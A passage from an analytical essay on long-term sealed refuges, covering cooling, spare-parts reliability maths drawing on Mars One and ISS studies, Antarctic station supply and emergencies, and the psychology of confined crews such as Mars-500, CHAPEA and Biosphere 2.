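| Ice melted over ten years | 94,000 tonnes | 770,000 tonnes |
| Water evaporated at the surface | 3.7 tonnes a day | 31 tonnes a day |

The last row is scaled down from one of Biosphere 2's cooling towers, which sheds 6.8 megawatts by evaporating 177 litres of water a minute. If the electricity comes from a reactor in the same rock, all these figures rise three- or fourfold, because a reactor turns only a quarter to a third of its heat into electricity.

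Groundwater looks like the best heat sink where it is available, and a heat exchanger can keep it separate from the refuge's own water. A refuge in a glacier would have plenty of ice, but melting 770,000 tonnes of it would leave a cavity about 95 metres long, wide and high, and the refuge would need somewhere to put the meltwater.

Even a refuge without a farm would need some cooling. The 630-metre tunnel would give Jebari's 150 people eight days of air. If its walls warmed by 10 °C, about 47 kilowatts of heat could escape through them for ten years. The residents' bodies would give off about 18 kilowatts, leaving room for less than 200 watts of electricity per person, which is too little for life support like the space station's.

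### How many spares?

Engineers usually describe random breakdowns by a failure rate $\lambda$, the average number of failures a year. Its inverse is the mean time between failures. If a machine runs for $\tau$ years, the chance that $n$ spares will be enough is

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{n} e^{-\lambda\tau}\,\frac{(\lambda\tau)^k}{k!}$$

Suppose a part fails once, on average, during the stay. One spare has a 74 percent chance of being enough, and four spares raise this above 99 percent. But a refuge needs enough spares for all its critical parts. Piontek, Owens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Supportability Concepts for Crewed Deep Space Exploration* that if each of five parts has a 99 percent chance of having enough spares, the chance that all five do is only about 95 percent. With 100 such parts, it falls to 37 percent. Bringing it back to 99 percent takes six spares of every part, although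 the refuge will use only one of each on average.

Do, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *An Independent Assessment of the Technical Feasibility of the Mars One Mission*, applied this kind of reasoning to a private plan to settle Mars. Mars One intended to send four people on a one-way trip every 26 months and to grow all their food. Using failure data from the space station where they could, Do and colleagues calculated how many spares the first crew needed for a 99 percent chance of lasting until the next delivery:

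| Part | Number in use | Mean time between failures | Planned replacement | Spares for about two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED crop lamp | 875 | 100 years | none | 40 |
| Hydrogen sensor in the oxygen generator | 1 | 7 years | every 3 months | 8 |
| Filter tank in the urine processor | 1 | 23 years | every month | 25 |
| Catalytic reactor in the water processor | 1 | 2.9 years | every 27 months | 7 |
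| Controller for the oxygen generator | 1 | 12 years | every 7.7 years | 4 |

If each lamp fails once a century on average, one in a set of 875 fails about every six weeks. Do and colleagues derived this failure rate by assuming that 1 percent of lamps fail during a one-year warranty, but LEDs wear out much sooner than a century. At a typical rated life of 50,000 hours, lamps that are always on last less than six years, so a ten-year farm would have to replace every one at least once. The lamps in the study weigh 13 kg each, and a single set for 100 people would weigh about 284 tonnes, more than the weight of ten years of stored food.

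The spares for four people came to 13.5 tonnes if the crew grew crops, or 10.4 tonnes if they ate stored food. Even after two decades, the version with crops needed more mass from Earth, because the farm's lamps and the machines that removed its surplus oxygen required so many spares. This supports the case for storing food in a refuge meant to last ten years.

Scaling up the spares estimate for the stored-food case to 100 people for ten years gives about 1,200 tonnes. That is probably too high, because a large group can share its stock. If 25 identical machines are likely to need 25 replacements in total, a shared stock of about 50 gives the same security as keeping six spares for each machine separately, or 150 in all. Harper and colleagues use a lower range for the space station's recycling systems, 343 to 467 kg of parts and other supplies per person a year, which would be 340 to 470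 tonnes for the same group over ten years. On either estimate, the spares would weigh more than the food. A refuge with a well and filtered outside air could do without most of these machines.

Under the Mars One plan, spares would have grown to 62 percent of the mass brought from Earth after 130 months, because each new crew would have added its own life support while all the older systems still needed parts. An updated study, *An independent assessment of the technical feasibility of the Mars One mission* (Do, Owens and colleagues, 2016), judged the plan infeasible as publicly described. A refuge with a fixed population would avoid this kind of growth. Its use of spares would rise roughly in proportion to time, then faster as the machines aged.

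In *Comments on the MIT Assessment of the Mars One Plan*, the NASA engineer Jones (2015) blames the large number of spares partly on the relatively low reliability of the station's life support. But when Do and colleagues doubled every mean time between failures, the mass of spares fell by only about 15 percent, because filters still needed changing on schedule and the crew still needed a few spares of everything.

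### What the space station's repairs taught

The International Space Station had been continuously crewed for 25 years by November 2025, according to Aerospace America's *25 Years of the International Space Station*, but it received frequent deliveries. Piontek and colleagues report that no crewed space mission up to 2022 went 200 days without resupply.

Owens and de Weck (2018), in *International Space Station Operational Experience and its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability*, compared predicted and updated failure rates for 50 life-support parts. Half were more reliable than predicted and 18 percent were less reliable. The rest had seen too little use for an update. The worst, a pump that moves urine into the distiller, failed nine times in about nine years, and its estimated failure rate rose almost eightfold.

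These corrections matter a great deal over a long stay. Owens and de Weck calculate that a 1.4-tonne life-support system needs 9.7 tonnes of spares for a 99.5 percent chance of having enough parts on a 1,200-day mission. Using the original estimates, planners would have packed 14.3 tonnes but far too few of some parts, and the true chance of running out would have been nearly 7 percent instead of the intended 0.5 percent.

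Having the right spare isn't always enough. Dillard (2012) argues in *Applying Lessons Learned from the ISS Maintenance Approach to Future Long Duration Missions* that crews must also be able to open the International Space Station's replaceable units and repair what is inside. To do the same, a refuge would need tools, test equipment, drawings and people who know how to use them.

A small workshop could make brackets, ducts, tanks, simple valves and flat gaskets, and could rewind a motor if it had copper wire. It could not make microchips, LEDs or most sensors, because those depend on factories with thousands of suppliers. It also could not make catalysts, water-purifying resins, filter membranes or precision bearings. Mars One conceded that its settlers would long depend on Earth for "complex spare parts". The 2016 study suggests 3D printing with local materials, which could produce simple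 shapes but not chips. Stockpiling parts has limits too, because rubber seals harden, batteries lose capacity and some electronic components deteriorate in storage.

### What a short run can prove

Suppose that a habitat runs for $T$ years without a failure, where failure means needing unplanned help from outside. A broken pump that the crew replaces from stock does not count. If failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of a clean run is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The largest rate that would still produce one at least 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound:

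$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Five years without a failure therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.6 failures a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting ten years without help is $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25 percent. The habitat may be much more reliable, but a five-year run is too short to show it. A 90 percent chance of lasting ten years requires a rate below about 0.0105 failures a year. Showing that would take some 285 system-years without a failure, such as 57 identical habitats running for five years each.

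The crewed closures of three months or more in Biosphere 2, BIOS-3, Lunar Palace 1 and the Chinese astronaut centre add up to about five and a half years. The oxygen that managers pumped into Biosphere 2 counts as a failure because it was unplanned help. A stricter count would add a second failure, when a crew member left for a few hours for surgery on an injured finger. One failure in five and a half years gives a best estimate of 0.18 failures a year and a 16 percent chance of lasting ten years without one. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.86 a year, which would make ten-year survival almost impossible. These estimates are crude because they combine such different habitats, and a new design could do better or worse than all of them.

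Engineers test a machine's parts separately as well as running the whole machine. Running 875 lamps on a bench for one year provides 875 lamp-years of data. Owens and de Weck describe how the space station's planners start with an estimate of each part's reliability and revise it after every failure or long trouble-free period. Engineers also remove the causes of failures they find, so the next version should be more reliable than the record of earlier versions suggests.

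Repairs change the odds even more. If a refuge has only one machine of a type that breaks down on average once every two years, and cannot fix it, the chance that it lasts ten years is 0.7 percent. If the refuge has two, either of which is enough, and the crew can always repair a broken one in 12 hours, the average repair time assumed in the Mars One study, the chance that both will ever be broken at once during those ten years is also about 0.7 percent.

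This reply works well for faults that affect one machine at a time. It works less well for faults that disable both machines at once, such as contaminated water or a shared design error, and for faults that arise from how working parts interact. Testing a pump or lamp on its own would not have revealed that rich soil and bare concrete together would use up Biosphere 2's oxygen. Component tests can replace many of the 285 system-years, but a refuge would still need long tests of the whole system, ideally in several copies.

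Owens and de Weck add that new or heavily modified equipment brings back much of the uncertainty that testing had removed. That is a reason to use ordinary industrial pumps, fans and generators with long service records, even where a newer machine would be lighter or more efficient.

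## Antarctic stations: fuel, resupply and rescue

About 40 Antarctic stations stay open all year. A refuge stocked with food and fuel would work much like one of these stations in winter, except that no relief would come in spring. Successive crews have spent 70 winters in a row at the South Pole, so they have far more practice at living from stores than the crews of closed habitats.

### What a year takes

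McMurdo, on the coast, is the largest station and the supply hub for the American programme. A tanker and a cargo ship resupply it through a channel cut by an icebreaker. *MSC Chartered Ship Completes Fuel Delivery for Operation Deep Freeze 2026* (Cannon, 2026) lists nearly 5 million gallons of diesel, over 400,000 of aviation fuel and 126,000 of gasoline, about 21 million litres in total, and describes this as two years' supply. The U.S. Coast Guard gives a slightly higher total and reports that the icebreaker turned 50 during the trip.

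Everything for the South Pole passes through McMurdo. According to the *South Pole Station Master Plan* (2025) from the National Science Foundation, which runs the American stations, three tractor convoys a year haul about 1.1 million litres of fuel across the ice, and ski-equipped LC-130 cargo planes fly in another 0.6 million. The station receives no deliveries for 274 days, from mid-February to mid-November.

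Concordia gets its heavy supplies from a coastal base 1,100 kilometres away. According to ESA's *Summer has arrived*, three convoys make the ten-day climb each summer, each carrying 150 tonnes of fuel, food and equipment. *Antarctic Traverse* puts the yearly total at about 400 tonnes and notes that workers load the first convoy's sleds nine months before it leaves. Supplies ordered too late for that loading can therefore take well over a year to arrive.

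| Station | People in summer and winter | Normal gap in access | Supplies per year | Time to run out after the last delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMurdo | 952 and 188 | 5 months | about 10 million litres of fuel | about 2 years |
| South Pole | 170 and 45 | 9 months | about 1.7 million litres of fuel | 11 to 14 months |
| Concordia | over 60 and about 13 | 9 months | about 400 tonnes in all | at least 9 months, perhaps 13 |

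The American crew sizes come from the U.S. Antarctic Program's *2025-2026 Science Planning Summary*. The times in the last column are for a crew that keeps using fuel at the normal rate.

### If the deliveries stopped

NSF wants about 1.6 million litres of fuel at the Pole when summer ends. The station uses 600 kilowatts on average, and its generators produce about 3.7 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the stock would last

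$$t = \frac{1{,}610{,}000 \times 3.7}{24 \times 600} \approx 413\ \text{days}$$

This covers only the power plant, whose waste heat also warms the buildings. Vehicles need fuel too, and clearing snow alone takes about 95,000 litres a year. If the crew used fuel at the rate of a typical year's deliveries, the stock would last about 345 days. Separate tanks hold an emergency reserve of 257,000 litres, which would add about two months if the 1.6 million litres does not already include it.

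A crew cut off in February would therefore get through the winter comfortably and run out of fuel between the following January and June. To last until the second November, they would have to cut average power to about 390 kilowatts from the first day. If they learned of the problem only when the first spring flight failed to arrive, they would have 139 days of fuel left at the normal rate and would have to run the station on about 230 kilowatts for a year.

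That looks possible, though a third winter would be much harder. Some of the electricity goes to telescopes and other instruments that the crew could switch off, and Raytheon Polar Services' *South Pole Station Emergency Energy Conservation*, an older operating procedure, already ranks what to switch off first. One of the station's two main sections, Pod B, also has its own generator, beds and kitchen, and the crew can seal it off from the rest.

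Food is unlikely to run out first. At 0.62 kg of dry food per person a day, 45 people eat about ten tonnes a year, less than 1 percent of the weight of a year's fuel, so a second year's rations are easy to keep in reserve. The South Pole station uses about 14 kilowatts per person in winter, compared with the 1 kilowatt assumed earlier for a refuge with stored food. A refuge would not have telescopes to run or an average outside temperature of −49 °C, but the 1-kilowatt assumption may still be too low.

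How long McMurdo's fuel would last without resupply depends heavily on when deliveries stop. The station had enough fuel for at least two years just after the 2026 tanker left, or longer if it stopped supplying aircraft and the South Pole, but it will have only its reserve just before the next tanker is due. An older National Academies report found that the station could not yet get through a missed delivery, even with tanks for 36 million litres.

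ESA's *The long winter ahead* describes Concordia as stocked for nine months, about the length of its winter. The table gives 13 months, on the assumption that Concordia, like the South Pole station, stocks 50% more than the winter requires.

The pandemic partly tested the supply line in the 2020–21 season, when no LC-130s flew to the Pole. The U.S. Antarctic Program's *South Pole Airlift* records that three tractor convoys brought 1.75 million litres of fuel instead, almost exactly what convoys and aircraft together had delivered the season before. Fuel made up 94 percent of the weight delivered in 2020–21. Small planes carried in 84 people, compared with 382 a year earlier. The programme coped well with losing one means of transport, but it still had full fuel tanks at McMurdo and the support of a working economy outside Antarctica.

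### Wind, sun and salad

Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station, which opened in 2009, runs mainly on nine wind turbines and solar panels, with diesel generators as backup. It is the usual example of a polar station that makes its own power, but people live there only in summer, when the sun hardly sets. Turbines can also help year-round stations on the windy coast. Australia installed two 300-kilowatt turbines at Mawson station in 2003, and they saved a good deal of diesel until the head of one fell off in 2017.

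The Pole is a worse site for wind and solar power. The sun stays low in summer and disappears for half the year. NSF reports that the wind is often too weak for turbines, while storm gusts can trip their brakes, and ice then builds up on the stopped blades. The station's one turbine no longer works. NSF thinks more wind and solar power may be feasible with current equipment but wants further research first.

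The best-documented polar farm is EDEN ISS, a greenhouse in two shipping containers that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) set up 400 metres from Neumayer III, Germany's coastal station. DLR's *EDEN ISS project presents results of a new greenhouse concept* (2019) reports a harvest of 268 kg from 12.5 square metres in nine and a half months. That was 93 grams a day for each of the ten people wintering there.

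The vegetables provided almost no energy. DLR's *The EDEN ISS greenhouse* explains that the project chose watery crops that store badly, such as lettuce, cucumbers, tomatoes and herbs. At about 200 kcal per kilogram, the harvest gave each person under 20 kcal a day, less than 1 percent of the energy in a normal diet. By typical values for those crops, it also gave each person around 20 mg of vitamin C a day, about twice what it takes to prevent scurvy.

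The greenhouse needed a lot of labour. DLR's *First harvest in the Antarctic greenhouse EDEN ISS* (2018) reports that Paul Zabel, the researcher who ran it, spent three to four hours a day tending the plants. If that held all season, each kilogram took nearly four hours of work, though Zabel was also setting up a new facility. In 2019 the station's winter crew took over and, according to DLR's *EDEN ISS*, harvested 106 kg between May and November, roughly half Zabel's monthly rate. A refuge's harvest rate would probably be closer to the crew's, since its gardeners will have other jobs.

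DLR found that the greenhouse needed less than half the power that planners had assumed for greenhouses in space. It still drew roughly 0.8 kilowatts per square metre, or 10 kilowatts in all. That is reasonable for growing fresh vegetables at a station that already runs large generators, but far too much for replacing stored staples, a use DLR did not propose.

### The fire at Vostok

The 1982 fire at Vostok, a Soviet and now Russian station high on the inland ice, is the closest Antarctic parallel to a refuge losing a vital system. It broke out on 12 April, at the start of winter, in the building that housed the power plant. The Conversation's *Building a telescope in the coldest place on Earth* reports that it killed one of the 20 men and destroyed all three diesel engines and their backups within 15 minutes. Gateway to Russia's *How do Russians survive in extreme polar conditions?* attributes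 the fire to a short circuit and says the fire extinguisher failed in the cold.

The survivors had no light, no heat and no way to melt snow for water, and no aircraft could reach them for about eight months. They got a worn-out engine from an ice-drilling project running and used it to power a radio. In Moscow, mechanics who had wintered at Vostok remembered where a scrapped engine lay buried under the snow. The crew dug it out and spent two months restoring it. A tractor from the coast reached them after 227 days, and all 19 were still alive.

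The Vostok crew's survival is strong evidence that a small, skilled group can improvise its way through a seemingly fatal disaster. It also shows how backups can fail from a shared cause. Vostok's spare engines were in the same building as the main ones, so the crew lost all of them in a single fire. They were saved by junk engines that nobody had counted as spares and that were still usable only by luck. People who knew the site also helped by radio, and a refuge might have no such people to call.

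Russia has since built a new station at Vostok. Meduza's *Trouble at the Vostok station* (2020) describes a design with four 200-kilowatt generators and two more on standby, for a winter crew of 15. That is ample protection against breakdowns, but protection against fire depends on how far apart the generators are. The South Pole station's arrangement is safer against fire because the emergency generator is in Pod B and the main power plant is in a separate structure under the snow.

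### When someone falls ill

By 2016, aircraft had evacuated patients from the South Pole station in winter three times, in 2001, 2003 and 2016. NSF's announcement of the 2016 evacuation, reproduced in *South Pole Medevac, June 2016*, cited a need for care "that is unavailable at the station". Two small Twin Otters flew from Calgary to Rothera, a British station on the Antarctic Peninsula, where their crews were to fit them with skis. The U.S. Antarctic Program's *South Pole Medical Evacuation Flight* (2016) explains that one was to go on to the Pole, about 2,400 kilometres away, while the other waited in case the first needed rescuing. The temperature at the Pole was about −59 °C. The magazine Skies reports that the operation took nine days and brought out two people.

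McMurdo is easier to reach. *US citizen flown out of Antarctica in daring mid-winter rescue mission* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that the Australian Antarctic Division asked for urgent help with a sick American there on 28 July 2026. Three days later an Airbus landed in the dark after a five-and-a-half-hour flight, and the patient was in a New Zealand hospital the same day. The patient was in serious condition on arrival, according to *American evacuated from US Antarctic base for emergency medical treatment* (ABC News, 2026).

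The record from the Pole gives a rough estimate of how often a refuge would face such a case. If an average of 30 people stayed for nine months in each of the first 60 winters, the total is about 1,350 person-years. Four patients left by air in that time, or about three per 1,000 person-years. A refuge of 100 people would reach 1,000 person-years in a decade, so it should expect at least three cases that a station would try to fly out.

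The true number would probably be higher. Winter crews are adults who have passed medical and dental examinations, and the estimate leaves out everyone who waited until spring or could not be flown out. A refuge meant to found a new population would also have pregnant women, infants and, in time, old people.

Station doctors sometimes need treatment themselves. The patient at the Pole in 2001 was the station's physician, Ronald Shemenski. Two years earlier Jerri Nielsen, then the station's doctor, had found a lump in her breast in midwinter. She performed her own biopsy with help from colleagues and consulted specialists by satellite. She then treated herself with chemotherapy drugs dropped by parachute until a plane could land in October. In 1961 Leonid Rogozov, the only doctor at a Soviet station, removed his own appendix under local anaesthetic. A refuge should therefore have at least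 two people who can operate, and over thirty years it would have to train their successors.

With two clinicians and a well-stocked clinic, a small group can stitch wounds, set most fractures, fill teeth, treat many infections and deliver most babies. If one clinician is a surgeon, the group can also remove an appendix or perform a caesarean, with other residents giving blood. It cannot offer radiotherapy, heart surgery or weeks of intensive care. Medicines also expire. Unopened insulin usually keeps for two or three years in a refrigerator, so a resident with type 1 diabetes would probably die a few years after deliveries ended.

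Many medical problems fall between these extremes, where poor care leads to disability instead of death. About two weeks after Biosphere 2 closed, Jane Poynter lost the tip of a finger in a rice-hulling machine. The crew's physician sewed it back on, but she had to leave for several hours for surgery. In a refuge, she would have had to stay inside and live with a shorter finger. Her departure counts against the claim that the mission was sealed, but it is weak evidence that the crew needed outside medicine to survive.

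### Crews that go home

The stations are convincing evidence that trained adults can live on stored supplies for most of a year in a place that would otherwise kill them within hours. Successive crews at the South Pole have done it under different managers and in different buildings, so success doesn't depend on one exceptional group. Isolation strains the crews, sometimes badly, but the stations have kept running.

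Extrapolating from these stations to a refuge lasting ten or thirty years is a large step. Crews have spent seventy winters at the Pole, but almost everyone leaves after one, and each new crew arrives healthy, recently trained and with fresh supplies. Nobody has shown how a crew would cope in its fifth year without relief if people were tired, two of the mechanics had died and the best tools were worn out. A few families have lived at Argentine and Chilean bases near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, and about eleven children have been born there, but no generation has grown up on the continent.

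The station at the Pole also needs a lot of upkeep. In winter it has four support workers for every scientist, which suggests that most of a refuge's residents would be busy keeping it running. Even so, the site wears out faster than a winter crew can repair it. NSF is using its third station at the Pole because snow and moving ice destroyed the first and undermined the second. The power plant, fuel tanks and garage stand under steel arches that snow has buried and is slowly crushing. The gap between the garage and the arch above it has shrunk from about 90 centimetres to 15. NSF expects equipment in the power-plant arch to touch the ceiling in less than ten years, although the generators are only halfway through their working lives. A new water well takes up to six years to order and install, and 65 percent of the vehicles are past their planned service life.

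A refuge in solid rock would not have to contend with ice, but its pipes, pumps and tunnels would need the same steady maintenance. At the Pole, summer crews and contractors do the heavy repairs with parts from abroad. *2020...hindsight and the future*, a chronicle by a former member of a winter crew, reports that the old well the station uses as a sewage pit filled up in February 2025, two days after the normal end of summer access. The crew switched to an emergency pit and began work on another in June. They could do this themselves, but replacing the arches is beyond any winter crew.

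Repairs of that size depend on federal funding, which has become less certain over the past two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* notes that President Trump cancelled the 234 million dollars Congress had set aside in 2025 for NSF's large construction projects. For 2026 the administration requested about 71 percent less for polar research but roughly level funding for polar infrastructure, with all three American stations staying open. The administration also ended the lease of the programme's research icebreaker, the *Nathaniel B. Palmer*. Congress rejected most of the cuts to NSF. Zhang's *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (2026) reports that the request for 2027 would cut the polar office by 13 percent, to 497 million dollars, and provide 60 million for Antarctic infrastructure and 900 million for a new ship.

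The stations have fared better than the research they were built for because the United States has a separate reason to keep them. A 1982 presidential memorandum requires NSF to occupy the South Pole year-round as part of an "active and influential presence" in Antarctica. A refuge might have to stay fully staffed and in good repair for decades in case of a catastrophe that may never come, and it would need backers with a reason to keep paying for that long.

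## Small groups in confinement

A refuge with plenty of food, fuel and spare parts could still fail if its residents stopped working together. Researchers study this danger by shutting volunteers in mock spacecraft and following Antarctic crews through the winter. People in these studies usually keep doing their jobs, but many withdraw from one another and a few suffer badly.

### Six men for 520 days

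In Mars-500, the longest simulated space mission, six men lived for 520 days in 550 cubic metres of sealed modules in Moscow. They were 27 to 38 years old and had trained together. The organisers paid them and let them quit at any time. In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) tracked the men's sleep and movement throughout with wrist sensors. Every week the men also answered questionnaires on mood and conflict and took a three-minute reaction test.

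On average the crew did well. They slept 7.4 hours a day, scored 2.2 out of 100 on a standard depression questionnaire, and all stayed to the end. But the averages hide large differences between the men:

| Man | Stress | Tiredness | Tendency to give flattering answers | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 81 | Slept partly at night and partly by day |
| b | 0 | 12 | 69 | Lived on a 25-hour day |
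| c | 22 | 42 | 56 | None |
| d | 1 | 9 | 56 | None |
| e | 31 | 37 | 25 | Symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks |
| f | 32 | 42 | 81 | Worsening insomnia |

All scores run from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the tendency to give flattering answers before the mission began.

Man b's waking hours shifted through the full 24-hour day about every 25 days. For 20 percent of the mission, either he or man a was asleep while everyone else was awake, or awake while everyone else slept. Man f slept only 6.5 hours a day and made 64 percent of the crew's lapses on the reaction test, nearly four times an equal share. Man e had symptoms at the level of mild depression in seven of the 74 weeks and moderate depression in one.

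The others may have felt worse than they admitted. Men a and b reported almost no stress, but both tended to give answers that made them look good, while e had the weakest tendency to do so. This tendency can't fully explain the men's reports, because f also had it strongly and complained freely. Basner and colleagues count c and d as the only men without disturbance or distress, which seems too favorable an assessment of c, who felt as tired as the man with insomnia.

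In 444 weekly questionnaires, the men recorded 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with each other. Two of the men, e and f, reported 85 percent of the conflicts. A refuge would have no mission control, so some of this friction might disappear, and some might be directed at whoever runs the refuge instead.

More than half of the variation in the men's answers came from stable differences between them, most of which appeared early. Basner and colleagues suggest that much shorter trials could therefore identify people who will cope badly. But a trial can be too short or too easy. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* notes that the 105-day pilot for Mars-500 had no effect on stress levels or sleep patterns. A sample of six men is also too small to show how common such problems are. If two people in six struggle, the true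 share could be from about 4 to 78 percent.

### Other simulated missions

An earlier experiment at the same institute, SFINCSS-99, went much worse. Four Russians spent 240 days in connected chambers, which they shared for part of that time with a second group of a Russian, an Austrian, a Japanese and a Canadian. One member of the second group quit on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. The Canadian, Judith Lapierre, the only woman, later said that two of the Russians had fought until there was blood on the walls and that the Russian commander had kissed her against her will. Basner and colleagues point out that these groups, unlike the Mars-500 crew, had not met or trained together beforehand.

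Mixed crews have since completed longer stays. Stepanova's *A year in isolation* describes SIRIUS-23, in which four women and two men from Russia and Belarus spent 366 days in the Moscow facility until November 2024. The organisers delayed supplies and once kept the crew awake for 36 hours. They also used software to search the crew's communications for signs of stress or conflict. Each of the two groups in the long Lunar Palace 1 run had two men and two women, aged 24 to 30.

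HI-SEAS, a dome on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, housed six people for a year in 2015–16 and other crews of six for eight months. A 2018 mission with a crew of four lasted only four days. One member went to hospital after an electric shock, another withdrew because she no longer felt safe, and the organisers called off the mission.

NASA's CHAPEA missions put four volunteers in a windowless habitat of 158 square metres inside a hangar in Houston. After the first mission, its commander, Kelly Haston, said the year had brought her closer to her crew and to the people she had left at home (Wall, *NASA's 1st year-long mock Mars mission wraps up in Houston*). She also told AFP that going to space would be harder now that she knew how it felt "to leave your people" (Mars Daily, 2024).

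The second CHAPEA crew lived in confinement from 19 October 2025 to 31 October 2026. *NASA Sealed 4 People Inside A Windowless Mars Simulation For 378 Days* (Hale, 2026) describes message delays of up to 22 minutes each way and supplies so limited that the crew kept count of dish soap and respirator filters. Around day 200 the organisers cut off all contact for two weeks, to imitate the period when the Sun blocks signals between Earth and Mars.

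During this blackout, the crew recorded their impressions for a NASA podcast, *CHAPEA 2* (2026). They had stopped their simulated Marswalks to avoid risk, practised for emergencies and stored their rubbish in the airlock. The medical officer, Ellen Ellis, found the habitat "eerily quiet" but thought the team was in "a sweet spot". The flight engineer, James Spicer, said the two weeks had not been terrible, since the crew could set their own schedule. These remarks are weak evidence about conflict, because all four were speaking together for a public broadcast. They also knew which day contact would return.

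After leaving the habitat, the crew said that psychological problems would be a greater challenge on Mars than repairs (Whitt, 2026, *Crew emerges from Mars habitat simulation after yearlong test*). They mentioned the quiet and the lack of personal time. NASA collected data on thinking, physical performance and stress, and planned two weeks of debriefings. Most of what the mission can teach about confinement depends on those data, but NASA's closing article gave no date for the results (Jspace News, 2026, *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends*).

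### Antarctic winters

Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld reviewed the psychology of polar expeditions in *The Lancet* in 2008. They found that expedition members often sleep badly, think less clearly, feel low or irritable, and quarrel, a pattern known as the winter-over syndrome. About 5 percent meet the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Many also come home more self-reliant and in better health.

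If cases are independent and occur at a rate of 5 percent, a crew of eight has a 34 percent chance of at least one. A refuge of 100 people would have about five on average, with a less than 1 percent chance of none. These figures assume that residents are as healthy as screened polar crews.

Relationships can deteriorate even when nobody becomes ill. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter* reports no change in scores on standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety and stress over the winter. But the share of people who found their team at least moderately cohesive fell from 96 percent in April to 58 percent in September. The share reporting at least moderate conflict in relationships rose from 30 to 73 percent, and the share reporting conflict over ways of working rose from 11 to 54 percent.

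*Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of twelve people over ten months at Concordia. In months 1, 3, 6 and 9, the crew answered questionnaires and wore sensors that registered anyone facing them within about 1.5 metres. Loneliness, conflict and suspicion all rose, while cohesion and people's ratings of their own work fell. The rise in suspicion mostly took mild forms, such as believing that others were gossiping, but one person's scores reached the severe range. French and Italian crew members spent increasing amounts of time with people of their own nationality.

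Crew members who had more contact with others reported more suspicion and conflict, the opposite of what usually happens in ordinary life. Crowding may have made people suspicious, or worried people may have sought company and found it unsatisfying. The sensors the crew wore could not distinguish a friendly talk from an argument, and some members took theirs off when they wanted to be left alone. Cantisani and colleagues contradict themselves on whether contact rose or fell over the winter, although their measurements indicate a fall.

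A fall would fit *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion* (Basner, Rennie and colleagues, 2026), in which two earlier Concordia crews, of 13 and 12 people, wore watches that detected one another. People spent more time alone as each winter went on. Some of this withdrawal may be useful. The University of Manchester's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of ‘psychological hibernation’, study finds* describes emotional dulling as a way to cope with darkness and confinement. Emotional dulling might help an adult through one winter, but it would be a poor way to raise a child for ten years.

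Each of these winters provides data on only one group, and groups differ a lot. Cantisani and colleagues cite earlier research on three South Pole crews whose social networks developed quite differently from year to year. Leadership and the mix of personalities may matter as much as the length of the stay.

### Is there a third-quarter slump?

Many writers on isolation expect morale to be lowest in the third quarter of a mission, whatever its length. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* gives the usual explanation, which is that by then the novelty has worn off but the end is still far away, and that morale recovers in the last quarter because the end is near.

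The best evidence is against a general slump in mood in the third quarter of a mission. Hawkes and Norris (2017), in *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel*, combined 21 studies with 1,826 participants and found no peak in negative mood at that point. Mood was worse at the start than at the end. Basner and colleagues did not find a third-quarter slump in Mars-500 either. The crew's depression scores were higher in the second half than in the first, but one crew member accounted for most of the increase.

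*Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms*, a study of Chinese sailors, seems to give only loose support to the theory that the third quarter of confinement is the hardest. In more than 70 percent of the men, symptoms rose during the first half of the voyage and fell during the second, which puts the worst point near the middle. The third quarter is probably hard for some crews and unremarkable for many others.

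The dispute has limited relevance to a refuge, because residents who don't know when they can leave have no third quarter. *Human social isolation and stress* reports a suggestion that the effect occurs only when isolation has a fixed end. A more important problem is that the conflict figures from the Antarctic winter were highest in September, the last month measured, so they don't show where the increase would have stopped if nobody had come to relieve the crew.

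### The split in Biosphere 2

The eight people in Biosphere 2 split into two groups of four before the first mission was half over. Abigail Alling, Mark Van Thillo, Sally Silverstone and Mark Nelson supported the project's managers and wanted above all to keep the building closed. Jane Poynter, Taber MacCallum, Linda Leigh and Roy Walford wanted outside scientists to have more say, and were more willing to bring in supplies if that would improve the research. According to Poynter, people who had been close friends barely spoke to each other. Hunger and low oxygen probably made the tension worse.

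The split followed a quarrel outside between the managers and their scientific advisers. In a 2015 paper on the crew's group dynamics, Nelson, Kathelin Gray and John Allen, the project's inventor, say that this struggle worsened the conflicts inside because each side sought allies among the crew. They use the psychoanalyst Wilfred Bion's distinction between a group that keeps to its task and one that slips into fighting, fleeing or turning on its leader, and they judge that the crew kept to its task. Nelson wrote in 2018 that nobody sabotaged another person's work, even unconsciously, because everyone could see that the building was keeping them alive.

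Both papers come from people on the same side of the dispute, since Nelson belonged to the faction that supported Allen's leadership. But the outcome supports their main claim, because people who disliked each other grew food, repaired pumps and managed the air together for two years. The crew also held feasts and two arts festivals by video link. A refuge could therefore survive considerable hostility as long as everyone depends on the same machines and can see that they do.

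People outside did more damage in 1994. On 1 April, a month into the second mission, the project's funder, Edward Bass, had federal marshals enforce a court order removing the managers. Their company was formally dissolved in June. A few nights after the marshals arrived, Alling and Van Thillo, both loyal and experienced former crew members, opened several of the sealed doors and broke some glass seals. Alling said that the crew might be in danger under the new managers and deserved a free choice about staying. According to the systems analyst Donella Meadows, about a tenth of the air was exchanged in roughly fifteen minutes, and the building otherwise leaked no more than that in a year. Opening the doors for equally sincere reasons could kill everyone in a refuge that was keeping out a pathogen.

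### The assault at SANAE IV

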